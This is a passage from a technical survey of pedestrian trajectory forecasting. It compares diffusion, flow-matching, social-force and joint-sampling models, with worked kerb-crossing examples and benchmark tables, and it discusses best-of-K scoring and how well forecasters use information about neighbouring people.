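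|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | (0, 0.56) | (0.5, −1.0) | (0.30, −0.15) |
| 0.8 s | (0, 1.12) | (−0.2, 0.3) | (−0.12, 1.08) |
| 1.2 s | (0, 1.68) | (1.1, 0.4) | (0.66, 1.58) |

The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noised path, the noise level and a summary of the observed past. It predicts the noise, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(y_k,k,x)\rVert^2$$

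To make a forecast, the program starts from pure noise and works back from level 100 to level 0, using

$$y_{k-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_k}}\left(y_k-\frac{\beta_k}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}}\,\epsilon_\theta(y_k,k,x)\right)+\sqrt{\beta_k}\;\xi$$

where $\beta_k$ sets how much noise level $k$ adds and $\xi$ is fresh random noise. With $\beta_k=0.05$ and a correct prediction of the noise, the first part of this update moves the last coordinate in the table from 1.58 to 1.59. The second part adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.22 metres. Each step removes only a little of the original noise, so the method needs many steps.

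Squared error normally produces an average of the possible futures, but here it averages only over the futures that fit the current noised path. Suppose $\bar\alpha_k=0.01$ and the network is given only the woman's noised position at 3 seconds, which is exactly where an average noised crossing would be. The probability that she is crossing is still only 34%, so the network's best estimate of the path is close to the overall mean. At $\bar\alpha_k=0.64$, the two noised futures are 4.8 metres apart and the noise is only 0.6 metres, so the estimate is close to one of them. Which one depends on the random numbers in the early steps. With a perfectly trained network, she would cross in 30% of samples.

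Gu and colleagues reused the encoder from Trajectron++, so comparing the two models is a fairly direct test of the generator. On the Stanford Drone Dataset, their model reduced the best-of-20 ADE from 8.98 to 7.61 pixels and the FDE from 19.0 to 14.3. On ETH/UCY, its FDE was slightly better than the published Trajectron++ result (0.38 metres against 0.41), but its ADE was slightly worse (0.21 against 0.19).

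The drone figures can't be compared with those in other papers because Gu and colleagues used a different protocol, as Mao and colleagues point out. Under the usual protocol, Mao and colleagues measured 9.73 and 15.32 pixels for the same model.

The model is also slow. It took 17.4 seconds to generate 512 trajectories on ZARA1, against 0.44 seconds for Trajectron++.

Gu and colleagues suggest stopping denoising early when a system needs more varied forecasts. This spreads out the predicted paths, but the extra spread is leftover noise. It doesn't increase the share of crossings, so stopping early is a poor way to look for rare behaviour.

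### Skipping steps

Mao and colleagues replaced most of the denoising with a network called a leapfrog initializer. From the observed past, it predicts a mean path, an overall spread and 20 positions within that spread, which together give 20 rough paths. The diffusion model then refines these paths in five steps. The researchers compared the methods on recordings of professional basketball. Each method received 2 seconds of movement, predicted the next 4 seconds and was scored on the best of its 20 paths.

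| Method | ADE / FDE | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard diffusion, 10 steps | 2.21 / 2.77 m | 87 ms |
| Standard diffusion, 100 steps | 0.94 / 1.21 m | 886 ms |
| DDIM, every 20th step | 1.02 / 1.51 m | 54 ms |
| Leapfrog, 5 steps | 0.81 / 1.10 m | 46 ms |

DDIM is a general shortcut that lets an already trained diffusion model skip noise levels. It is almost as fast as the leapfrog model, so the initializer's main advantage is accuracy. Much of that advantage probably comes from training the initializer with the closest-guess loss and producing all 20 paths together, so that they can spread out. On American football recordings, the ADE was 0.89 metres with coordinated paths and 1.18 metres with independent ones. But the share of paths that cross is no longer an estimate of the probability of a crossing, which is true of any forecaster that pushes its samples apart.

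*Intention-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead guides the denoising with two predictions about the person. The short-term prediction is a direction and strength of movement for each future step, calculated from acceleration. The long-term prediction is a list of candidate end points, each with a probability. A small network sets how strongly each prediction influences the denoising, and a second network corrects the noise estimate. Liu and colleagues train the model with 100 noise levels but sample with DDIM, moving 20 levels at a time.

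Their best-of-20 errors on ETH/UCY averaged 0.19 metres (ADE) and 0.31 metres (FDE). Both averages are 1 centimetre lower than those of the flow-matching model described below, but on HOTEL the new model did worse, with errors of 0.15 and 0.24 metres against 0.11 and 0.17. The paper reports no likelihood, calibration or run time. Its drone comparison lists Gu and colleagues' original error of 7.61 pixels beside results from the usual protocol.

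How the model handles end points is a bigger safety concern. When forecasting, it uses only the most probable end point. For the woman at the kerb, that would be the pavement, so the guidance would push every sample away from a crossing, even though there is a 30% chance she will cross. The starting noise could still produce some crossings, but their share of the samples would no longer reflect that probability.

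The end-point probabilities themselves are also doubtful. The printed loss subtracts the log probability of the candidate closest to the recorded end point and adds the log probabilities of all the others. With two candidates, a true split of 70/30 and a predicted probability $a$ for the pavement, the expected loss is

$$0.7\,\ln\frac{1-a}{a}+0.3\,\ln\frac{a}{1-a}=0.4\,\ln\frac{1-a}{a}$$

This keeps falling as $a$ approaches 100%. Minimising it would therefore turn a 70% chance into a near certainty, though limited training may not go that far. Adding candidates helps only up to a point. The ADE fell from 0.24 metres with one candidate to 0.19 with five, but rose to 0.27 with twenty.

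### Flow matching

Flow matching also starts from noise, but the network learns a velocity instead of predicting the noise. Training draws noise $Y^0$, takes a recorded future $Y^1$, and picks a point on the straight line between them:

$$Y^t=(1-t)\,Y^0+t\,Y^1,\qquad \mathcal L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(Y^t,x,t)-(Y^1-Y^0)\rVert^2$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (a finished path) and does not represent real time. For the woman's recorded position of (0, 1.68) and noise of (1.1, 0.4), the halfway point is (0.55, 1.04) and the target velocity is (−1.1, 1.28). To make a forecast, the program starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity in small steps.

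Sampling needs more than one step, even though the training lines are straight, because at $t=0$ the noise carries no information about which future it was paired with. The best velocity there is the mean future minus the noise, so a full step along it lands on the mean future from any starting point. For the woman at the kerb, every one-step sample would put her at (2.94, 1.26), the same useless average that a point forecast gives. With small steps, the route bends towards one future as $t$ increases.

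*MoFlow* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to generate forecasts in one step. The first network, the teacher, takes 100 steps to output 20 versions of the whole scene together, with a probability for each. It is trained with the closest-guess loss, so it is no longer a standard flow-matching model, and its samples are not guaranteed to follow the true odds. The second network, the student, generates 20 sets of paths for each training scene. The program finds the set closest to the teacher's and adjusts the student to bring it closer. The distance rises if the student's set misses one of the teacher's paths or includes a path far from all of them.

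On the basketball recordings, the researchers measured the following best-of-20 errors and times per scene on the same hardware.

| Forecaster | Network runs | ADE / FDE after 4 s | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard diffusion | 100 | 0.93 / 1.20 m | 796 ms |
| Leapfrog | 6 | 0.81 / 1.10 m | 22 ms |
| MoFlow teacher | 100 | 0.71 / 0.87 m | 33 ms |
| MoFlow student | 1 | 0.71 / 0.87 m | 0.7 ms |

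The student needs 100 times fewer network runs than the teacher and is about 47 times faster. It is no less accurate on basketball and about 1 centimetre worse on ETH/UCY, where the teacher's errors are 0.20 and 0.32 metres. On the drone recordings the error grows more, from 7.50 to 7.85 pixels in ADE and from 11.96 to 12.86 in FDE. The student's training loss compares only paths, so it doesn't learn the teacher's probabilities.

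Fu and colleagues checked whether the faster models kept the spread of the slower ones, using a measure of the distance between a model's own samples. Standard diffusion scored 6.4 metres, and the leapfrog model built on it scored 15.7. Some of the leapfrog paths ran in implausible directions, including backcourt violations, in which the attacking team illegally takes the ball back over the halfway line. The MoFlow teacher and student scored 5.9 and 5.8, so MoFlow's lower error doesn't come from spreading its guesses more widely. However, a narrower spread doesn't mean that its probabilities are right.

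All these errors are calculated by picking the best guess for each player separately. When the same one of the 20 scenes was used for every player, the teacher's ADE rose from 0.71 to 1.71 metres and standard diffusion's from 0.94 to 2.40 metres.

### What a planner can use

The models differ most in how easily a planner can obtain a probability or a particular rare future.

| Model | Probability of a given path | How to produce a rare crossing on purpose |
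|---|---|---|
| CVAE, discrete latent | Exact sum over the modes | Choose its latent value, if it has its own |
| CVAE, continuous latent | Lower bound, or an estimate from samples | Draw many samples |
| Normalizing flow | Exact | Propose a crossing and calculate its density |
| Diffusion | Lower bound, or a slow calculation | Guide the denoising towards the far kerb |
| Flow matching, standard | Slow calculation along the whole route from noise | Guide the velocity towards the far kerb |
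| MoFlow student | None | Draw many sets |

The main practical advantage of the slower models is that they can be guided. Liu and colleagues describe TRACE, a 2023 diffusion model by Rempe and colleagues that can steer generated pedestrians to chosen waypoints, speeds or social groups. A planner could use such a model to generate a crossing without drawing thousands of samples. But a guided crossing shows only what a crossing might look like, so the planner would need another source, such as a goal map or a classifier, to estimate its probability.

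There is little evidence that the newer generators produce more accurate probabilities, because the papers rarely test them. Of the pedestrian forecasters in this section, only Trajectron++ has a measured likelihood. The rest are evaluated mainly by best-of-20 error, which has barely improved on ETH/UCY. The ADE was 0.21 metres for both the 2022 diffusion model and the leapfrog model, 0.20 for MoFlow and 0.19 for the 2026 intention-guided model. Fu and colleagues say that results on these recordings have levelled off, partly because the datasets are small. The goal-map forecaster by Mangalam and colleagues had already reached 0.18 in 2021, though Gu and colleagues note that it used scene images and 10,000 samples.

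Run times have improved far more, and they matter for a car. Suppose the forecasting time adds directly to the delay before the car recognises that the woman has turned into the road. Without this delay, a car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road is sure to stop in time only if she is at least 2.6 metres from its path when she turns, and she is 3.3 metres away. A delay of 886 milliseconds raises the required gap to 3.9 metres, so the car might not stop in time. The leapfrog model's 46 milliseconds adds only 6 centimetres to the original 2.6 metres.

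Those times come from desktop or data-centre graphics processors and exclude the time needed to detect and track people. Liu and Olaverri-Monreal's small CVAE takes about 2 milliseconds per forecast, twice as long as the model it extends, but they ran it on an A100, a data-centre processor that a delivery robot would not normally carry. Salzmann and colleagues tested Trajectron++ on a laptop with a 2.7 GHz processor and 8 GB of memory, where it took up to 1.2 seconds, depending on how many people were in the scene and how much they interacted.

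## Keeping futures plausible: places, bodies and other people

A forecast path through a wall is impossible if the map is right. A path through another person is also impossible, although people do brush past each other. Walking against custom, such as keeping to the less-used side of a corridor, is possible but less common. A forecaster that gives all three zero probability will rule out some things people do.

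### Who decides what is acceptable

In most forecasting research, a program determines whether a predicted path is socially acceptable. In Social GAN, that program is the discriminator, so "socially acceptable" means "similar to the training recordings". Kothari and Alahi (2022), in *Safety-compliant Generative Adversarial Networks for Human Trajectory Forecasting*, found that such forecasters had low distance errors but often predicted collisions between people. They attribute this to discriminators that don't fully model how people interact, since a path that passes through another person can look normal on its own. Their version models interactions at every past and future time step, in both the generator and the discriminator. It also uses the discriminator during forecasting to correct sampled paths that collide.

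Other researchers count collisions, but the count depends on the threshold. *Joint Metrics Matter* (Weng, Hoshino and colleagues, 2023) counts a collision when two predicted paths come within 20 centimetres of each other. This misses two people whose centres pass 25 centimetres apart, even though their shoulders would overlap. A much larger threshold would be wrong too. Lee and colleagues report that 22.5% of the pedestrians in the ETH/UCY recordings had someone within 45 centimetres, so a 45-centimetre threshold would wrongly count them as colliding.

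Norms also differ between places. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, note that people tend to keep right in the United States, Spain and Germany and left in Singapore, Japan and India. The distance people prefer to keep from others varies with country, age and gender. Their dataset covers eight sites in five countries, while all but one of the earlier pedestrian datasets they list cover only one country. However, seven of the eight sites are university campuses and the other is a science museum, so the people recorded may differ less from country to country than the general populations do.

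Even within one place, not everyone follows the custom for which side to take. In *Go left or right?* (2019), participants walked between opposite points of a circle and had to pass each other in the middle. They went right in 68.75% of cases, but some individuals consistently preferred the left. In *Experimental study on the evading behavior of individual pedestrians* (2019), conducted in Japan, between 53% and 63% of 32 people turned left before an obstacle, depending on the set-up. With only 32 people, chance alone could explain any one of these percentages.

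*Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (2009) suggests that side preferences emerge because passing is easier when both people favour the same side, and that people then learn these preferences by imitation. The preferences don't have to match the traffic rules. Pedestrians in some parts of Great Britain keep right, although traffic there keeps left. A forecaster should therefore treat a side preference as a probability and be ready to re-estimate it in a new place.

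### The social force model

The best-known hand-written rules of walking come from Helbing and Molnár (1995), in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*. Their model calculates how a pedestrian's preferred velocity $\mathbf w$ changes:

$$\frac{d\mathbf w}{dt}=\frac{v^0\mathbf e-\mathbf v}{\tau}+\sum_{\beta}\mathbf F_{\beta}+\sum_{B}\mathbf F_{B}+\sum_{i}\mathbf F_{i}+\text{fluctuations}$$

The first term pulls her actual velocity $\mathbf v$ towards her desired speed $v^0$ in the direction $\mathbf e$ of her destination. The sums add repulsion from every other pedestrian $\beta$, repulsion from every wall or other border $B$, and attraction to friends, window displays and other things $i$. The fluctuations are random. Her actual velocity equals $\mathbf w$, with her speed capped at 1.3 times the desired speed. The "forces" represent her motivation to speed up, slow down or turn, not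 physical pushes.

Helbing and Molnár used an average desired speed of 1.34 metres per second and a relaxation time $\tau$ of 0.5 seconds, so a person starting from rest initially accelerates at 2.7 m/s². A wall $d$ metres away adds an acceleration of $50e^{-d/0.2}$ m/s² away from it, which is 0.3 m/s² at 1 metre and 4.1 m/s² at half a metre.

Repulsion between people comes from a potential that extends in front of a walker, because she needs that space for her next steps:

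$$V=2.1\,e^{-b/0.3},\qquad 2b=\sqrt{\left(\lVert \mathbf r\rVert+\lVert \mathbf r-s\,\mathbf e_\beta\rVert\right)^2-s^2}$$

Here $\mathbf r$ is the position relative to the other pedestrian, $\mathbf e_\beta$ is that pedestrian's direction, and $s$ is the distance they cover in 2 seconds. The force is the downhill slope of $V$. It is 0.45 m/s² three metres in front of someone walking at 1.34 metres per second, and practically zero at the same distance from someone standing still. Forces from outside a 200-degree field of view are halved.

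A head-on meeting shows how the model can produce two modes. Suppose the walker is 1.34 metres from an oncoming pedestrian and directly in his path. The potential has a sharp ridge along that line, so the sideways force on her has no defined direction. If she is 1 centimetre to one side, the force accelerates her further to that side at almost 7 m/s², so a tiny offset determines which way she goes. Helbing and Molnár included the fluctuations partly to handle such ties, for example when passing an obstacle on the left or right is equally good.

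In their simulations, people on a 10-metre-wide walkway sorted themselves into about four lanes by direction, and groups at a narrow door took turns, although neither behaviour was an explicit rule. But the simulations left out the fluctuations, so each starting arrangement led to only one future.

The model also needs to be given a destination. It predicts that the woman at the kerb will stay on the pavement or cross the road depending on which destination it is given. It can give each path a realistic shape, but the 70/30 odds must come from another source.

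### Pooling, graphs and attention

Current forecasting models replace the fixed forces with learned ones. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual design, which adds a second encoder for a person's relation to each neighbour.

The designs differ mainly in how they combine information about a person's neighbours. Pooling turns it into one list of numbers, for example by averaging. This works for any number of people, but if only one of ten neighbours is on a collision course, that neighbour contributes only a tenth of the average. A graph connects only the people who might influence each other, and its links can run one way. For example, a person walking behind someone reacts to the person in front, who may not react in return.

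Attention can weight neighbours as well as time steps. The network computes a query from the person and a key and a value from each neighbour. With $Q$, $K$ and $V$ for the tables of queries, keys and values, and $d$ for the length of a key, the result is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 100%. Three neighbours with scores of 2, 0 and 0 get weights of about 79%, 11% and 11%. Even if none of the neighbours matters, their weights still add up to 100%, unless the design also gives a weight to the person herself or to an empty option.

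Shi points out that most forecasters pool all kinds of interaction together. Shi's network sorts each pair of people, at each time step, into one of several learned types. The types have no labels, so a researcher has to work out afterwards whether one of them corresponds to, say, avoiding a collision or ignoring someone.

### Sampling people together

Forecasts made separately for each person may be incompatible. In the corridor example, each person is equally likely to step to either side, so sampling their paths separately produces a collision half the time.

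Custom reduces collisions only slightly. If each person steps to their own right with a probability of 69%, about the share in the circle experiment, 43% of the combinations still collide, compared with 50% at even odds. With five such pairs in a scene and even odds, only one sample in 32 has no collisions.

*From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (Konstantinidis, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to get a joint forecast for traffic. The simplest is to combine the separate forecasts for each person. If each of $N$ people has $K$ possible paths, there are $K^N$ combinations, so six paths each gives 36 combinations for two people and about 60 million for ten. A beam search avoids listing them all by adding one person at a time and keeping only the highest-scoring combinations.

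However, the score is the product of the individual probabilities. In the corridor, all four combinations score 25%, including the two that collide, so the score doesn't distinguish compatible paths from incompatible ones.

Another way is to change the training loss. With $e_n^{(k)}$ for the error of person $n$ in sample $k$, the two versions of the closest-guess loss are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{marginal}}=\sum_n\min_k e_n^{(k)}\qquad\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{joint}}=\min_k\sum_n e_n^{(k)}$$

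Suppose both people in the corridor actually stepped right. In one sample, only the first person steps right, and in the other, only the second does. Both samples end in a collision, but the marginal loss is zero because it takes each person's path from a different sample. The joint loss must use one whole sample for both people, so it is above zero.

Weng and colleagues added the joint loss to AgentFormer, a variational forecaster built from transformer layers, and kept the marginal loss. On ETH/UCY, the resulting model's average collision rate was 16% lower than that of the previous best method.

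A fixed number of whole-scene samples has to cover more combinations as the crowd grows. If five independent pairs of people meet in corridors and each pair has two ways to pass without colliding, there are 32 collision-free outcomes. In *Scene Transformer* (2021), a joint forecaster's errors for individuals grew with the number of people to predict, while a marginal forecaster's did not. The joint forecaster's predictions had fewer overlaps, though, and it was competitive without exponentially many samples.

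One reason may be that most people in a scene don't affect each other. *FJMP* (2022) uses this by keeping only the strongest interactions in its graph, and it cites an earlier forecaster, ScePT, that splits the scene into small interacting groups. With the five corridor pairs split this way, each pair would need only two futures.

A CVAE can also generate the whole scene together. Konstantinidis and colleagues describe one that draws a set of latent variables for everyone and turns each draw into a complete scene. It can generate as many scenes as time allows.

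Removing predicted collisions is risky when the car is part of the forecast. Recordings contain hardly any crashes, so a joint model learns that pedestrians and cars avoid each other. If a designer also deletes every sample in which the woman and the car collide, either she waits or the car brakes in all the remaining samples. A planner that counts collisions then finds none, even if driving on would be dangerous. It makes sense to delete samples in which two pedestrians walk through each other, but the planner needs those in which a pedestrian and the car collide.

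### Maps and rules

Maps of walls, roads and pavements, like the one in the goal-map forecaster, reduce uncertainty because fixed obstacles rarely change, as Finet and colleagues explain. But these maps don't show moving people, and doors, furniture and construction work can make them out of date.

A simple way to apply a map is to multiply the forecast probability $p(y)$ of each future by a weight $m(y)$ and rescale:

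$$p'(y)=\frac{p(y)\,m(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(y')\,m(y')}$$

A weight of zero is reasonable for a path through a solid wall, but not for a path that only breaks a rule about where people should walk. Suppose a designer assumes that pedestrians cross only at marked crossings, and there is none near the woman at the kerb. The model would then give her crossing a weight of zero, even though she has a 30% chance of crossing.

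The table shows the effect of different weights. The last column assumes that she then makes a movement 1,000 times more likely from someone about to cross than from someone staying, and that the system updates the earlier probability by Bayes' rule.

| Weight on crossing here | Chance of crossing | After she starts to turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 4.1% | 97.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.4% | 81% |
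| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Even a weight of 0.01 keeps the probability of a crossing above the 0.1% braking threshold. If the weight is zero, no later observation can raise that probability above zero.

The 30% in this example is also the share of people who crossed at similar spots. Some of the others may have stayed on the pavement because there was no marked crossing, so the figure already includes the rule's effect, and a further weight would count it twice. A rule-based weight is more useful where the forecaster has little data, and it should stay above zero for anything a person could physically do.

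### What the legs show

A robot's camera can record a person's body as well as her position. In *Legs Over Arms*, Le, Song and Xiao (2026) tested which body parts help predict where people will walk. They used JRDB, which contains recordings from a mobile robot with a 360-degree camera. Their forecaster, a reimplementation of an existing transformer, took in 2 seconds of movement and produced six possible futures for the next 4 seconds. Some versions also received the 3D positions of body points such as knees and ankles.

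| Added body points | ADE, closest of six | ADE, likeliest path | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 m | 0.71 m | 0.86 |
| Whole body, 33 points | 0.37 m | 0.68 m | 0.88 |
| Upper body, 10 points | 0.38 m | 0.83 m | 0.82 |
| Lower body, 10 points | 0.34 m | 0.61 m | 0.65 |

The lower body helped most. The drop in negative log-likelihood from 0.86 to 0.65 means the model assigned the recorded positions a density about 23% higher on average (as a geometric mean).

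These results probably overstate what a robot could achieve today. The three-dimensional points came from fitting a body model to whole sequences of images, which Le and colleagues say may not suit real-time use on a robot. If the fit for an early frame also used later frames, part of the gain could come from information about the future. Using the whole body also gave worse predictions than using the legs alone, even though the 33 whole-body points include the 10 lower-body ones. The small amount of data may explain that, and the results have no error bars.

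Two-dimensional points, which a program can find in a single image, helped less. On the part of JRDB with both kinds of points, they reduced the closest-of-six error from 0.42 to 0.41 metres, while three-dimensional leg points reduced it to 0.37. JRDB's images often cut off the legs or heads of people close to the robot. On the researchers' own recordings from crowded canteens and hallways, where the camera could see whole bodies, two-dimensional points reduced the error from 1.10 to 1.02 metres. Using only the lower body gave 1.03, so the legs alone no longer had an advantage.

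Seeing the body narrows the range of futures but does not reduce it to one. Even with the leg points, the most likely path had nearly twice the error of the closest of the six. Suppose 60% of people who are about to cross turn a foot towards the road, and 10% of those who stay do the same. If the woman at the kerb turns her foot, her chance of crossing rises from 30% to 72%. If she doesn't, it falls to 16%. Either way, the car still has to allow for both futures.

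### Whether forecasters use their neighbours

Adding an interaction module doesn't guarantee that the network uses it. Makansi and colleagues tested trained forecasting models after removing everyone from the input except the person whose path the model was predicting. The table gives the average error of the closest guess. PECNet is a model that predicts end points first.

| Forecaster and recordings | With neighbours | Without |
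|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, ETH/UCY | 0.30 m | 0.31 m |
| PECNet, Stanford drone | 9.29 px | 9.28 px |
| Trajectron++, nuScenes driving | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Trajectron++, basketball | 4.86 | 6.62 |

The neighbours made a clear difference only in basketball. The researchers also measured each neighbour's contribution with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding that neighbour to every possible group of the other inputs. On the ordinary recordings, even the most useful neighbour contributed almost nothing, and a random person copied from another time or place contributed about as much. The basketball result shows that these networks can learn interactions when the training data has enough of them.

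An average over everyone can also hide a benefit in the rare encounters where a collision is possible, which are the cases that matter most for a robot. In Lee and colleagues' training data from ETH/UCY, only 9% of the samples involve possible collisions. If information about neighbours cut the error by a tenth only in those samples, and errors were otherwise similar, the overall ADE would fall from 0.300 to 0.297 metres, and both figures round to 0.30.

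Later tests on driving data found a larger effect. In *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026), removing all neighbours raised the error of the forecaster MTR from 0.70 to 0.89 metres on Waymo's recordings. The error of another forecaster, QEANet, rose only from 1.05 to 1.12 metres on nuScenes. Both networks had trained with neighbours present, so removing neighbours only for the test may do more harm than training without them would.

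The researchers also found that some neighbours improve a forecast while many others make it worse. When QEANet used only the helpful ones, its error fell to 0.96 metres. That figure is hard to interpret because they used the recorded future to decide which neighbours were helpful. Selecting neighbours that happened to improve the forecast would lower the error even if every neighbour's effect were random.

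*Selective Social-Interaction via Individual Importance for Fast Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) has the same limitation. It hides each neighbour in turn, keeps the forecast that turns out most accurate, and finds that this is more accurate than using every neighbour. The paper also trains a network to estimate each neighbour's importance in advance, but this improves accuracy only in certain cases.

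More worryingly, Jost and colleagues found that when they retrained QEANet from different random starting weights, the neighbours that counted as helpful differed between copies almost as much as if they had been picked at random. Removing road users whom human annotators had marked as irrelevant also changed the errors of MTR and another forecaster by 13% and 17% on average. Similarly, *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?* (Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues, 2021) showed that small, carefully chosen changes to the input can make the forecast paths collide.

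Social information appears more useful when networks trained with it are compared with networks trained without it. In *Three-Step Hierarchical Transformer for Multi-Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2026), adding other pedestrians cut the ADE from 1.35 to 1.02 on JTA. That dataset was made with a video game, whose characters may interact more predictably than real people. *Socialality Anchors* (2026) reports improvements of up to 40% in ADE on ETH/UCY and the Stanford recordings when the network's input includes which people are walking as a group, with no change in the network's size. This suggests that the recordings contain social information that a network may not learn on its own.

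Even in basketball, including more neighbours does not always improve a forecast. *SRA* (2026) tested three forecasters with the 3, 5 or 10 most relevant neighbours and found that five were usually enough. MoFlow's average displacement error (ADE) was 0.703 metres with three neighbours, 0.695 with five and 0.704 with ten. The leapfrog diffusion model's final displacement error (FDE) doubled to 2.30 metres with ten neighbours, but its ADE hardly changed, so the FDE figure may be a mistake.

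### What language models add

Language-based forecasters can learn about social behaviour through extra tasks. LMTraj, for example, also learns to predict destinations, walking groups, possible collisions and whether one person is copying another's movement. Lee and colleagues set out to improve LMTraj with reward training, and compared it before and after that training with four conventional forecasters on ETH/UCY.

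| Forecaster | People who collide | People with someone within 45 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | not given | 22.5% |
| Four conventional forecasters | 2.2–3.0% | 26.0–27.1% |
| LMTraj | 2.5% | 25.7% |
| LMTraj after the rewards | 2.1% | 23.4% |

Before the rewards were added, LMTraj was no better than the conventional forecasters at avoiding collisions, and its spacing was only slightly more realistic. Most of the improvement came from the rewards, so the results are weak evidence that understanding language helps predict how people make way for each other.

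Lee and colleagues got more accurate predictions by training on only the 1% of examples about which LMTraj was most uncertain. ADE was 0.204 metres, compared with 0.221 when they used all the data. Of the selected examples, 25% involved possible collisions, compared with 9% of the whole training set. Conventional forecasters might also benefit from more training on encounters.

The accuracy of language models still depends on where their training data comes from. When Lee and colleagues trained their forecaster on ETH/UCY and tested it on the Stanford recordings, its final error was 15.3 pixels. That was better than LMTraj's 17.9, but the same forecaster's error was only 9.5 pixels when it was trained on Stanford data.

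## Scoring a set of futures

Most of the errors quoted so far for forecasters that return several paths are best-of-K errors. A program compares each of the $K$ predicted paths with the recorded one and keeps the smallest error:

$$\mathrm{minADE}_K=\min_{k}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat Y^{t,(k)}-Y^t\rVert\qquad\qquad \mathrm{minFDE}_K=\min_{k}\lVert \hat Y^{T,(k)}-Y^{T}\rVert$$

Pedestrian papers usually set $K$ to 20, and driving papers to five or six.

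*FlowATC* (2026), a paper on forecasting aircraft, gives the usual reason for this score. After the same observed path, a plane may turn left, turn right, carry on or enter a holding pattern. A score for single paths would penalise a forecaster for covering all of these, even if one of its paths was almost exactly right. The paper reports errors for $K$ of 1, 5 and 20, which shows how quickly extra paths improve coverage. Finet and colleagues describe a measure that summarises such results in one number, the area under the curve of minADE against $K$.

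### Credit for scatter

Suppose that at some other kerb 90% of people stay on the pavement, 9% cross and 1% turn back, all at 1.4 metres per second. If a forecaster draws three paths independently using these probabilities, all three will usually stay on the pavement, and after 3 seconds the closest path will be, on average, 0.48 metres from where the person actually is. If it instead returns one path of each kind, one of them will always match what the person does, so the error will be zero.

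The second forecaster has the better score, but a planner that estimated the chance of a crossing by counting its paths would get 33% instead of 9%. Like the closest-guess loss, the score ignores every path except the closest, so adding 17 paths through a wall would not raise it. Finding the closest path also requires a recording of what happened next, which a car deciding whether to brake doesn't have.

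In *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) analyse the same kind of score for simulated drivers who follow the car in front. A score is strictly proper if the true distribution has a better expected score than any other. The closest-guess score is not strictly proper, and the distribution that scores best changes with the number of guesses. With squared error and a very large number of guesses, the best-scoring spread for a bell curve in $n$ dimensions is $\sqrt{1+2/n}$ times the true spread. For a single position on the ground, where $n = 2$, that is 41% too wide, the same distortion as in the square-root result for training. For 1,200 coordinates the formula gives an excess of only 0.08%, but with realistic numbers of guesses the best-scoring spread moved by more than 130%.

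### A straight line with random turns

Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, tested how much of the published accuracy can be achieved without a neural network. Their method repeats a person's last observed step 12 times. To compare it fairly with forecasters that return 20 paths, they also made a version that rotates the direction by a random angle with a standard deviation of 25 degrees. The table gives the ADE in metres over 4.8 seconds. RED is a recurrent network that they retrained.

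| Recordings | Straight line | RED | Random turns, best of 20 | Social GAN, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| HOTEL | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| ZARA1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| ZARA2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| UNIV | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The random turns reduced the average error from 0.39 to 0.28 metres without adding any knowledge of where people go. That average is lower than Social GAN's, although Social GAN had lower errors on three of the five sets. The straight line's advantage over RED comes almost entirely from HOTEL. On the other four sets, their errors differ by at most 2 centimetres.

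The best single-output result that Schöller and colleagues copied from another paper was an error of 0.45 metres. Comparisons with that figure are less reliable because Schöller and colleagues included people with as few as two recorded future steps, and errors tend to be smaller over shorter futures. If the other paper counted only full 12-step futures, its task was harder.

The researchers then looked for reasons why the networks did no better.

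Most people at HOTEL walk up or down the image, while most people in the other recordings walk across it. Networks trained on absolute positions showed scene bias, because they learned the usual directions in the other recordings and applied them to HOTEL. A simple feed-forward network had an error of 1.59 metres there. Using relative movements as input reduced the error to 0.45 metres, and randomly rotating the training paths reduced it to 0.30 metres.

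Networks trained on only the last movement were as accurate as those trained on the full history. The feed-forward network's error was 0.41 metres with only the last movement and 0.42 metres with the full history. RED's errors were 0.40 and 0.41 metres.

**Interaction.** Adding the past positions of the 12 nearest neighbours raised one network's error from 0.42 to 0.47 metres and the other's from 0.41 to 0.45. Even with the neighbours' true future positions, which no real system could have, both networks had errors of 0.44 metres, higher than without neighbour data.

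The last result shows only that these networks couldn't use the information, which may still be useful. An ideal forecaster could ignore useless inputs, so extra inputs would never make it worse. Schöller and colleagues leave open whether interactions are unpredictable or just have little effect on the average error.

The finding about history may not apply to vehicles. *Recover to Predict* (Zhou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that a leading driving forecaster became much less accurate as the observed history got shorter. Part of that loss comes from testing a network on shorter histories than it was trained on, but training a separate network for each length recovered only a modest part of the lost accuracy.

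*Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods With Respect to Autonomous Driving* (2024) reached a milder conclusion about single forecasts of pedestrians than Schöller and colleagues did. It found that constant velocity was a good approximation in most cases, but that predicting common pedestrian behaviour required additional features.

### Evenly spaced guesses

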